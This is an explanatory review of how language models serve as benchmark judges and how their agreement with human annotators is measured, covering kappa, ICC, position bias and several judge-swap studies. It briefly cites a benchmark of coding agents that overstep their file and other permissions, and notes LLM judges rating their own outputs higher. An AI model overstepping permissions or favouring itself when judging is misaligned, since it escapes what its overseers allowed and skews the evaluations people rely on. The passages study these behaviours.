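# Language models as judges: their agreement with human annotators, and whether benchmark conclusions survive a change of judge

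## How language models came to grade benchmarks, and what is inferred from their verdicts

AI developers compare their systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. In many benchmarks, a second large language model (LLM) now does the scoring. The benchmark's makers prompt this model, called an LLM judge, to score an answer or choose the better of two. Its judgment on each item is called a verdict. The usual argument for relying on these verdicts is that they match those of human annotators about as often as annotators match one another. Researchers dispute how much this agreement establishes, and whether a benchmark would give the same winner, ranking or score with a different judge.

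Language models now commonly grade benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, compares the leading models using an index of nine evaluations, described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Language models do some or all of the grading in at least four of them, which carry 45% of the index's weight. Test suites and similar programs grade most of the others.

### Why not programs, or people?

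A program can grade a multiple-choice test by comparing each answer with a stored key, but this method doesn't work for open-ended tasks. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, for example, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked chatbots to write a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii and then to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. Thousands of different posts would be good answers, so an exact comparison with any stored post would fail nearly all of them. The older metrics BLEU and ROUGE, devised for translation and summarization, compare more loosely by counting the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference text. But they would score a copy of the reference with one false claim above a good post about a different beach, because the copy shares nearly all its phrases with the reference and the good post shares few. *A Survey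 on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) notes that such metrics assume a target that someone can formalize.

Human annotators can judge the quality of a model's answers, but they are expensive. For fairly light work, Zheng and colleagues paid annotators $20 to judge 20 questions, or about $35 an hour. Expert work takes far longer. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare work products from their own occupations, such as spreadsheets and slide decks. One comparison took over an hour on average, and evaluating each model took nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks. The total of 1,980 comparisons per model would take one expert about a working year. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to reproduce machine-learning papers from scratch. An expert needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt, while their LLM judge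 could grade one for about $66.

### One judgment, step by step

You et al. write judging as ŷ = J(x, C), where J is the judge, x is the item being evaluated, C is the rest of the prompt and ŷ is the verdict. The judge receives no evidence beyond x and C.

In Zheng and colleagues' procedure, two systems answer the same question. A script inserts the question and both answers into a fixed prompt, labelling the answers Assistant A and Assistant B. The prompt tells a language model to act as an impartial judge and to consider the answers' helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but to disregard their order, their length and the assistants' names. The model writes a short explanation and ends with a code for A, B or a tie, which the script extracts.

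When a question has a right answer, the judging prompt can include a reference solution. One test question asked for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which is $280. One chatbot answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4, as judge, marked $295 correct and repeated the wrong sum in its explanation, although it reached $280 when given the question alone. Zheng and colleagues then had GPT-4 solve each problem first and put that solution into the judging prompt. On their small set of maths questions, the wrong answers it accepted fell from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20.

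The script then repeats the judgment with the two answers in the opposite order to control for position bias, the tendency of LLM judges to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. When the two answers were very similar and came from the same model, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 24%. Zheng and colleagues therefore counted a win only if the same answer won both times, and recorded a tie otherwise. Another method needs only one judgment per pair: it randomizes the order so that the bias evens out over many items.

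Choosing between two answers is one of three common formats. In another, the judge sees one answer and gives it a score, for instance from 1 to 10. MT-Bench, the question set in the 2023 paper, averages 160 such scores per system, which gave GPT-4 8.99 and GPT-3.5 7.94. Scoring requires relatively few judgments, because their number grows only in proportion to the number of systems, whereas thirty systems make 435 pairs to compare. But Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to change more than pairwise results if the judge model changed.

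The remaining format is pass or fail against a rubric, a list of specific criteria. Starace and colleagues split 20 papers into 8,316 criteria and arranged them as trees. The judge marks each criterion 1 or 0, each branch takes the weighted average of the criteria below it, and the value at the root is the score. Other benchmarks give credit for a task only if the model meets every criterion. GDP.pdf, for example, has 100 tasks on long professional documents, with about 13 criteria per task, and its headline figure counts only the tasks on which a model meets all of them. This rule magnifies small differences in how strict judges are. If the criteria were independent, a judge that passed 92% of them would give credit for about 34% of tasks, while one that passed 90% would give credit for only about 25%.

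The grading format can affect how closely a judge agrees with people. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had GPT-5.4 and human annotators assess the same work using both rubrics and direct comparisons. The rank correlation between the model's ordering and the annotators' averaged 0.20 with rubrics and 0.38 with direct comparisons.

### From pairwise wins to strengths

Scores and rubric results need only an average. Pairwise verdicts need a further step, because they record who beat whom, and the systems may not all have met equally often. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each system i a positive strength πᵢ and assumes that

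P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

Suppose a judge compares three systems on 30 questions per pair. A beats B 20 times, B beats C 20 times, and A beats C 24 times. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) describes a procedure for finding the strengths that goes back to Ernst Zermelo in 1929. Every strength starts at 1. Each round then replaces a system's strength with its total wins divided by a sum over its opponents, where each opponent adds the number of comparisons between the two systems divided by the sum of their current strengths. A has 44 wins and its sum is 30/2 + 30/2 = 30, so its new strength is 1.47. B gets 1.00 and C gets 0.53. After more rounds and rescaling so that the geometric mean is 1, the values settle at 2, 1 and 0.5. They fit the data exactly, since 2/(2 + 1) is 20 wins in 30 and 2/(2 + 0.5) is 24 in 30. With this scaling, a strength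 is the odds of beating an average system, so A's odds are two to one.

The model can also predict results for pairs the judge never compared. If the judge had not compared A with C, the other two results would have given the same strengths and predicted those 24 wins. But the model assumes that one number per system is enough. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each by 20 to 10, the model would give all three a strength of 1 and predict an even split for each pair.

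Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, applied the Bradley-Terry model to votes from visitors to a public website, who put a question to two anonymous chatbots and pick the better reply. They chose pairwise votes because it is hard to hold many people to one grading scale. Benchmarks with LLM judges use the same calculation, but a language model picks the better reply.

### The 2023 study

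Most of the confidence in LLM judges goes back to the paper by Zheng and colleagues. Its benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Six models answered them, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model without chat training. The human reference, meaning the labels a judge is compared against, came from 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes. A second comparison used 3,000 votes from the first month of Chatbot Arena.

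The paper defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges of given types return the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. This is item-level agreement, which compares verdicts one by one. The results below are for MT-Bench, with GPT-4 choosing between pairs of answers.

| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn, ties counted | 66% | 63% | 33% |
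| First turn, ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Second turn, ties counted | 66% | 67% | 33% |
| Second turn, ties left out | 85% | 82% | 50% |

On the Arena votes, GPT-4 agreed with people 64% of the time with ties and 87% without.

The best-known agreement figures exclude ties. Excluding them cut the votes behind GPT-4's first-turn figure from 1,343 to 859. It also removed every question on which GPT-4's verdict changed when the answers were swapped, because those counted as ties. Agreement rose from about 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, and the six models were very unequal. Raw percentages also include agreement that would occur by chance. *Rating Roulette* (2025) recomputed agreement between people on MT-Bench and found 0.827 as a raw proportion but 0.478 on a chance-corrected scale.

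Zheng and colleagues also noted in an appendix that a judge can exceed the human–human agreement rate by siding with the majority, even if it notices nothing the people missed. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. On the first turn, with ties excluded, a person agreed with the majority vote 90% of the time, and they gave this as the ceiling for GPT-4's 85%.

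In "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena", the systems' win rates under LLM judges closely followed those under human judges, although GPT-4 and Claude-v1 each gave themselves a higher win rate than people gave them, a possible sign of self-preference. The paper concluded that LLM judges match human preferences as well as people match each other, and "could become a new standard in future benchmarks".

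Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, attribute the wide adoption of LLM judges to early demonstrations that their scores correlate with human ones. *Idea2Plan* (2025), a benchmark of research plans, called grading by hand "prohibitively expensive" and cited the 2023 paper for using LLM judges instead. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, still quoted the "over 80%" figure in October 2026, when GPT-4 was several generations old. Some researchers have been more reserved. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader that agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and they still recommended using experts.

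### The inference in four premises

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) shows the usual reasoning in compact form. The study uses an LLM judge to compare AI work on GDPval tasks with an expert's, and supports the verdicts with two checks. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, and three judges from different companies agreed with one another, pair by pair, 72% to 77% of the time. To get from figures like these to a trustworthy benchmark result takes four premises:

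1. The agreement figure measures shared judgment. When the judge and a person return the same verdict, they do so because both have responded to the same quality in the answer.
2. The human labels are a fit standard. They record what the benchmark is meant to measure, so a verdict that departs from them is a mistake.
3. Errors on single items wash out in the ranking. A judge that is wrong on one item in five is wrong about as often in favour of each system as against it, and an average over hundreds of items puts the systems in the right order.
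4. A second judge that agrees is independent confirmation. Two models from different companies would be unlikely to make the same mistake on the same item.

### What a benchmark can conclude

The last step of the inference is to draw a benchmark conclusion from the scores, which can be one of several kinds. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra led GDP.pdf with 33.2%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 28.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 26.2%. That result includes a winner, a ranking and three absolute scores. A separate claim is that two models differ significantly, meaning by more than chance in the choice of questions would explain. With 100 tasks, the standard error of a rate near 28% can reach 4.5 percentage points, so the 2-point gap between second and third place may be due to chance. Chiang and colleagues account for this uncertainty by defining a model's rank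 as one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie wholly above its own. The last kind is a threshold claim, for example that a system passes a safety bar or matches human experts on half of the tasks.

A judge swap, where a different model scores the same answers and everything else is held fixed, can change one of these conclusions without changing the others. In the invented scores below, the pass mark is 60 and differences under 4 points are within sampling error.

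| Scored by | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70 | 68 | 62 |
| Judge 1 | 55 | 53 | 47 |
| Judge 2 | 70 | 63 | 65 |
| Judge 3 | 68 | 69 | 62 |

Judge 1 produces the same ranking as the human annotators and the same gaps between systems, but it gives all three systems failing scores. Judge 2 agrees with the annotators on the winner and on which systems pass, but it reverses the order of B and C and makes A's lead over B look significant. Judge 3's scores are all within two points of the annotators' scores and confirm that A and B are too close to separate, but it ranks a different system first.

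In real marking too, the model whose average mark is closest to that of human markers may not be the one that best matches their ranking. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven models marked up to 56 student projects that teaching assistants had already marked out of 100. All seven gave lower marks on average than the assistants. GPT-6 Sol's marks were 48.1 points lower but correlated with the assistants' at 0.61. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to the assistants' average, at 6.3 points lower, but had the weakest correlation of the seven, 0.46. GPT-6 Sol would have been the better of the two for a course that only needed to rank students, but with a pass mark of 50 it would have failed most of a class that the assistants had given marks in the eighties.

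## Measuring agreement: percentages, chance correction and correlation

How an agreement figure is calculated partly determines whether it measures shared judgment. The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement that occurs by chance. If two raters each passed 90% of answers at random, without reading them, they would agree on 82% on average, with both passing 81% and both failing 1%.

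Cohen's kappa (κ), which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. pₑ is the sum, over all labels, of the share of items the first rater gave that label multiplied by the share the second rater gave it. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

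Suppose people pass 90 of 100 answers. A judge passes the same 90 and 7 of the 10 that people failed, so it catches only 3 of the 10 bad answers. Agreement is 93%. Chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.876, so κ is 0.054 / 0.124, or about 0.44.

A second judge could also reach 93% agreement by passing 84 of the 90 good answers and 1 of the 10 bad ones. Its κ would be 0.68, so κ differs between two judges with the same percent agreement. But κ doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes. The true positive rate (the share of good answers that the judge passes) and the true negative rate (the share of bad answers that it fails) together show this. They are 100% and 30% for the first judge, and 93% and 90% for the second.

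### Judges that approve nearly everything

Some real judges resemble the first judge. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model then marked every comment from all 14 models as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid, because they gave wrong advice or referred to code the student had not written.

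Most judges recognized over 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would agree with the experts on about 91% of comments, less than the 92.5% that a program approving every comment would reach. Its κ would be about 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but had the lowest true positive rate, 83.8%. Those rates imply agreement of only about 82%, so anyone choosing a judge by percent agreement would have rejected the one that caught the most invalid comments.

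A majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments, and more than a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all 14. Jain and colleagues instead rejected a comment whenever at least four judges called it invalid. This rule still caught only 30.9% of invalid comments, but its estimate of each model's share of valid comments was never off by more than 2.8 percentage points, against 17.6 for the worst single judge. The estimates were close because the rule wrongly rejected about as many valid comments as it wrongly accepted invalid ones, so the errors nearly cancelled. The rule would be a poor way to decide which comments to show a student. With expert labels for five models' comments, estimating each judge's two error rates and correcting for them reduced the largest error to 1.2 points.

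A judge that misses errors also makes systems look more alike. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show why. If the true pass rate of a system is x, the judge will report

y = TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x),

where TPR is the true positive rate and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of bad answers that the judge passes. The reported gap between two systems is therefore the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, a quantity known as Youden's J. In the student-code data, 86.5% of GPT-4's comments were valid and 95.4% of Claude 3 Opus's. A judge with a TPR of 96% and an FPR of 75% has a J of 0.21. It would report 93.2% and 95.0%, shrinking a gap of 8.9 points to 1.9.

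Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by J or by balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, which ranks judges in the same order. Unlike percent agreement and κ, neither measure depends on how common bad answers are. In one of their cases, 8.3% of 1,000 responses broke a safety policy. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the acceptable responses, while Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B has the higher percent agreement (90% to 85%) and the higher κ (0.42 to 0.38, calculated from their counts), but A has the higher J (0.61 to 0.49).

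I would not call A clearly better, though.

One judge's many false alarms add sampling noise. When violation rates are near 8%, the measured gap between two systems, divided by its sampling error, is almost the same under both judges. In a simulation of 100,000 choices among three judges, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking systems in 75.2% of choices, compared with 67.5% for the judge with the highest percent agreement.

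### When one label is rare

κ can fall to zero or below even though two raters agree on nearly everything. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, ratings on one quality scale matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet κ was −0.11. Fourteen items are enough to produce these figures. Let one rater give the top mark to all but one item and the other to all but two, with no overlap among the three exceptions. They agree on 11 of 14 items, or 78.6%, but chance agreement is 80.6%.

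Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and some researchers drop κ because of it. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) instead reports raw agreement and two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. With two labels, PABAK assumes chance agreement is one half, while AC1 gives a low estimate of it when one label dominates. Both can still give a lenient judge a high score. The judge that caught only 3 in 10 of the bad answers has a PABAK of 0.86 and an AC1 of 0.92.

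A low κ on rare labels can also reflect real disagreement. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, compared Gemini 3 Flash with human annotators. κ was 0.85 for violations involving file reading, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two rare kinds of violation. The paper attributes the negative values largely to the κ paradox. But with two labels, κ is negative only if the judge flags a smaller share of the real violations than of the harmless cases. High raw agreement comes mostly from harmless cases that neither the judge nor the humans flagged. There are too few violations to show that the judge is bad at finding them, but the data give no evidence that it is good.

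### Scores instead of labels

Percent agreement and plain κ treat a score of 8 against 9 as no better than 2 against 9. Weighted κ gives larger disagreements a larger penalty:

κ_w = 1 − (observed average penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance).

Weighted κ usually penalizes a disagreement by the distance between the two scores or by the square of that distance. Krippendorff's α, like weighted κ, is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it calculates expected disagreement from all the raters' labels pooled together. It works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with labels, ranks or scores.

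The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between items, as opposed to differences between raters. For n items and k raters, the version for absolute agreement of a single rater is

ICC = (MS_I − MS_E) / (MS_I + (k − 1)MS_E + (k/n)(MS_R − MS_E)),

where the three mean squares measure variation between items (MS_I), between raters (MS_R) and in what remains (MS_E). Pearson correlation measures only how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Rank correlations use only the order. Kendall's τ, for example, is the share of pairs of items that both raters order alike minus the share that they order differently.

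Suppose people score five answers 9, 8, 6, 5 and 3, and a judge scores them 8, 7, 5, 4 and 2, one point lower each time. The table also includes the earlier pass-or-fail example for comparison.

| Statistic | Question it answers | 7 of 10 bad answers passed | Every score one point low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | How often are the verdicts identical? | 93% | 0% |
| Cohen's κ | How far does exact agreement exceed chance? | 0.44 | −0.09 |
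| Weighted κ (squared distance) | The same, if near misses cost less? | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Krippendorff's α | How far does disagreement fall below chance, for any number of raters? | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | Could one rater's scores stand in for another's? | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Pearson correlation | Do the scores rise and fall together? | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Rank correlation | Do the raters put the items in the same order? | 0.53 | 1.00 |

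A correlation can't show that one judge is stricter than another, because adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. Other fields have long made the mistake of using correlation alone to measure agreement. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies*, a review of questionnaires for palliative-care patients, found that 18 of 29 studies with continuous scores used a correlation without an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC).

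Comparing two versions of the ICC is a simple way to check for a constant error. The ICC for consistency ignores differences between the raters' average scores. In this example it is 1.00, while the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.92. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating both, because a higher value for consistency indicates systematic bias.

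The ICC also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. If people had scored four answers 7, 7, 6 and 6, and the judge had scored them 6, 6, 5 and 5, the judge would again be off by one point on each, but the absolute-agreement ICC would be 0.40. An ICC from a varied set of answers is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will do on answers that are close to one another in quality.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

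Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) made the largest comparison of these statistics in *Reliability without Validity*. In March and April 2026 they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges across nine providers. The judges assessed 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, where the human reference is a preference; 350 items from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct; and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. The researchers used one prompt format for all judges and set the temperature (the randomness of a model's output) to zero. They also turned off or limited reasoning in models that normally reason before answering, so the results may not hold for those models with full reasoning.

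The table gives percent agreement and κ for nine of the judges, with each judge's rank by κ among the 21.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9%, κ 0.51 (1st) | 96.4%, κ 0.84 (2nd) | 95.6%, κ 0.90 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8%, κ 0.49 (2nd) | 95.6%, κ 0.88 (1st) | 94.3%, κ 0.88 (4th) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5%, κ 0.49 (3rd) | 79.1%, κ 0.55 (13th) | 92.1%, κ 0.83 (12th) |
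| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1%, κ 0.47 (5th) | 66.4%, κ 0.28 (20th) | 89.2%, κ 0.77 (17th) |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6%, κ 0.46 (7th) | 81.2%, κ 0.61 (9th) | 94.0%, κ 0.88 (5th) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2%, κ 0.44 (15th) | 83.1%, κ 0.65 (7th) | 93.7%, κ 0.87 (6th) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8%, κ 0.43 (17th) | 86.8%, κ 0.72 (5th) | 92.0%, κ 0.83 (10th) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0%, κ 0.41 (18th) | 64.5%, κ 0.29 (19th) | 82.9%, κ 0.62 (21st) |
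| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8%, κ 0.38 (21st) | 69.6%, κ 0.37 (16th) | 90.1%, κ 0.80 (15th) |

Eleven judges moved four or more places between benchmarks. The largest move is given as 14 places in the paper's abstract and 15 in its results section. The κ values support 15, since Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, ahead of only Mixtral 8x22B.

Many of the smaller changes in rank probably mean little. On MT-Bench, all 21 judges have a κ between 0.38 and 0.51, and those ranked 7th to 17th are within 0.03 of each other. The standard error of each κ is about 0.015 even if the items are independent, so sampling alone could reorder much of the list. But on JudgeBench, κ ranges from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama's fall there is far too large to be noise, and suggests that a judge can match people's preferences fairly well while often failing to tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

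RewardBench also showed how κ can fail. The standard way of loading the data puts every chosen answer in position A, so the human label is always A. Observed agreement and chance agreement then both equal the share of items on which the judge picks A, which makes κ exactly zero for every judge, regardless of its accuracy. Norman and colleagues had predicted that κ would stay near zero on this benchmark. Once they randomized the positions, it ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

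### Does chance explain the gap?

The study's main claim concerns what Norman and colleagues call kappa deflation. On MT-Bench, percent agreement exceeded κ by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points for every judge, and they conclude that raw agreement overstates the judges' ability by that much. Some gap is unavoidable. Rearranging the formula gives

pₒ − κ = (1 − pₒ) · pₑ / (1 − pₑ),

which is positive for any imperfect judge whenever some agreement is expected by chance. Norman and colleagues acknowledge that the effect follows directly from Cohen's formula. What needs explaining is its size.

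Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time, and the reported κ is 0.51. With two equally common labels, chance agreement would be one half and κ would be 0.70. With three equally common labels, as the paper assumes for MT-Bench, chance agreement would be one third and κ would be 0.77.

The two figures most likely cover different items. The percentage leaves out comparisons that people called ties. The paper does not state explicitly whether κ includes them, but it lists MT-Bench's labels as A, B and tie, and its chance rate of one third makes sense only with three labels. Including ties also roughly reproduces the reported κ. Suppose people call 200 of 1,000 comparisons ties and divide the rest evenly between A and B. A judge that never calls a tie, and picks the same winner in 84.9% of the other 800, agrees with people on 679 of the 1,000. Chance agreement is 40%, so κ is 0.47,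 well within the reported range.

The paper's values of Krippendorff's α are also consistent with judges calling fewer ties than people do. α is lower than κ when two raters use the labels at different rates. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the two statistics are identical to three decimals for all 21 judges. On MT-Bench, α is lower for every judge, by 0.005 to 0.020. Position bias alone probably doesn't explain this difference, because it appears even for Claude Opus 4.6, which chose the two positions almost equally often.

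In the 2023 MT-Bench results from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4's agreement was 85% without ties and 66% with ties counted. If chance agreement is one third, the 66% corresponds to a κ of 0.49. Ties account for slightly more than half of the 36-point drop from 85% to 0.49, contributing 19 points if they are restored before correcting for chance and 21 if the correction comes first.

When two raters use two labels at the same rates, the formula for chance agreement gives 50% for an even split and 82% for a split of 90 to 10. This contradicts Norman and colleagues' explanation that balanced labels raise chance agreement. They also describe RewardBench's labels as imbalanced, although randomizing the positions balanced them. κ on RewardBench is close to the value expected for two balanced labels. Claude Opus 4.6's 94.3% agreement should give 0.89, and the reported figure is 0.88.

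JudgeBench has a smaller discrepancy. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a higher percentage than Claude Opus 4.6 but a lower κ, and no single set of two-way labels could produce both pairs of figures. Perhaps the percentage leaves out the judges' own ties as well. κ can still be compared between judges on the same benchmark, but the 34 to 41 points don't measure how much agreement is due to luck.

### Repeatability and validity

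A judge can be perfectly repeatable and still be wrong, for example if it always chooses the first answer. To measure repeatability, Norman and colleagues ran 17 of the judges three to five times on the same items and calculated Krippendorff's α across the runs. They also swapped the order of the answers and counted how often the verdict changed.

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, with an α of 0.992 on MT-Bench and 0.979 on JudgeBench. Yet swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench items and 37% of JudgeBench items. On MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an α of 0.988 and changed 12% of its verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 was less repeatable than either on that benchmark, with an α of 0.958, but changed only 4% of its verdicts.

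The paper measures position bias as the distance between one half and the share of verdicts for the first position. It reports 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and calls anything above 0.10 severe. These values look too high for that definition. Ignoring ties, the distance can be at most half the share of verdicts that change when the answers swap places, or about 0.09 for Qwen and 0.06 for Gemini. The reported figures may instead be the difference between the two positions' shares, which is twice the distance. If so, neither judge's bias would exceed the paper's threshold for severe, although the changed verdicts are still a problem.

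Minimax M2.7 changed its verdict on 18% of MT-Bench items, nearly as often as Qwen, but its reported position bias was only 0.020 and its repeatability was among the lowest, at 0.888. Because its changes went in both directions, averaging more runs would remove much of the error. Repeating Qwen's judgments in the same order would only reproduce the same bias.

### The effect of the grading scale

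Agreement can also change when only the scoring scale changes. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six language models scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. Every rater scored every item on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and could use fractions on all three, so in principle the scales allowed equally fine distinctions.

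The ICC between the students' average score and the models' average score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Single models agreed less closely with the students. GPT-4o, the best, reached 0.816 on the 0–5 scale, and Mistral 7B reached 0.596.

These results only weakly support a general rule that 0–5 is best. Its lead over 0–100 is only 0.013, and the overall pattern reversed on MT-Bench, with 0.517 on 0–5, 0.570 on 0–10 and 0.470 on 0–100. Each of those figures is based on 25 items. The students also rescored everything on each scale, so the low result on 0–10 may not be due to the judges. Agreement among the six male students fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, while agreement among the six women barely changed.

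In a larger test without human scores, Li and colleagues compared each model's scores for the same items across the three scales and found evidence that the scale affects the models' own scoring. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic language, the scores were almost interchangeable, with an average ICC of about 0.95. On MT-Bench, the average was about 0.74, and for Mistral 7B it was 0.48. Changing the scale on MT-Bench changed which answers Mistral rated highly, so converting its scores between scales would not make them comparable.

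The breakdown by benchmark also shows that pooling can overstate a judge's agreement with humans on some tasks. On the 0–5 scale, the models' and students' average scores differed by 8.5% of the scale on MT-Bench and by 13% on ToxiGen, yet the ICC was only 0.517 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.862 on ToxiGen. This is probably because the MT-Bench answers varied less in quality, so even small errors were large compared with the differences between answers. The pooled ICC of 0.853 combines both kinds of item, so someone using these judges to compare chatbots of similar quality should expect agreement closer to the MT-Bench figure.

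## Human labels as the standard: disagreement between people and tests for replacing them

How often a judge agrees with people means little without knowing how often two people agree on the same items. GPT-4 on MT-Bench, with ties counted, and the automated grader for GDPval both agreed with people 66% of the time. Two people agreed with each other 63% of the time on MT-Bench, slightly less often than GPT-4 agreed with people, but two experts agreed 71% of the time on GDPval, more often than the grader agreed with experts.

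GPT-4's 85% agreement with people on MT-Bench, excluding ties, was not measured on the same items as the 81% agreement between two people. The 85% omits questions on which GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers. Those questions were probably harder, and the 81% includes them.

### How noisy votes hold down a perfect judge

Suppose one of two answers is really better on every item, and each person picks it 80% of the time, making mistakes independently of everyone else. Two people then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items. A judge that always picks the better answer agrees with a single person only 80% of the time, because the person is wrong on the rest. In general, a judge with accuracy a agrees with a person of accuracy p on a share

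ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)

of the items. The table applies this to three judges, and to references that take the majority of several votes.

| Judge's true accuracy | Against one vote | Against a majority of three | Against a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 90% | 74% | 82% | 85% |
| 80%, the same as a person | 68% | 74% | 77% |

Scoring judges against single votes makes them look more alike, since a 20-point difference in accuracy appears as 12 points. A judge no better than a person scores 9 points higher against a majority of five than against one vote, so comparing a judge's agreement with a majority to the agreement between two individuals unfairly favors the judge.

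The 80% ceiling assumes that people are equally reliable on every item. They would also agree 68% of the time if they were unanimous on 36% of the items and evenly split on the other 64%. No judge can expect to match more than half the votes on the split items, so the ceiling would then be 68%. For two-way choices on which people agree at a rate h, the highest agreement a judge can expect with a random person's vote is between h and (1 + √(2h − 1))/2. For MT-Bench without ties, that limit is between 81% and 89%, so GPT-4's 85% may already have been close to it.

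### Votes, rubric labels and facts

What disagreement between people means depends on what they were labelling. In a casual preference vote, two people who choose different answers may both be right about their own taste. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) measured agreement between people on 20 datasets using Krippendorff's α. It was 0.28 for preferences between chatbot replies, 0.12 for generated images, 0.04 for generated videos and 0.01 for synthetic speech, where there is almost no shared preference for a judge to learn.

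Experts who apply a rubric agree far more. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three annotators compared each of 1,994 answers with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. Their average κ with one another was 0.80. Part of that agreement comes from their preparation. They studied model examples, then needed 80% accuracy on a 350-task pilot to continue. Anyone who interpreted the rubric differently presumably either changed their interpretation or failed the pilot. The agreement therefore shows that annotators can apply the rubric consistently, but not that the rubric captures what users need.

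Checkable facts do not depend on annotators, who can get them wrong. CIFAR-10H, one of Omar and colleagues' datasets, contains small photographs, each belonging to one of ten classes. It has human labels as well as the original ones, and the average annotator is right 94% of the time. A judge can do well against preferences and badly against facts, as Llama 3.3 70B did on MT-Bench and JudgeBench respectively.

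### The alternative annotator test

Comparing two percentages doesn't establish how large a shortfall is acceptable or whether it could be due to chance. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison into a statistical test. They take a sample of items that several people have labelled, set one person aside, and check whether the model's labels or that person's are closer to everyone else's.

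Suppose four people have judged whether a chatbot's reply is supportive. The model and one of the four, Dana, are each compared with the other three, who said yes, yes and no. The model said yes, matching two of them, and Dana said no, matching one, so the model wins this item. If Dana had also said yes, both would get credit. For numerical scores, closeness is measured by the root mean square distance from the other three people's scores.

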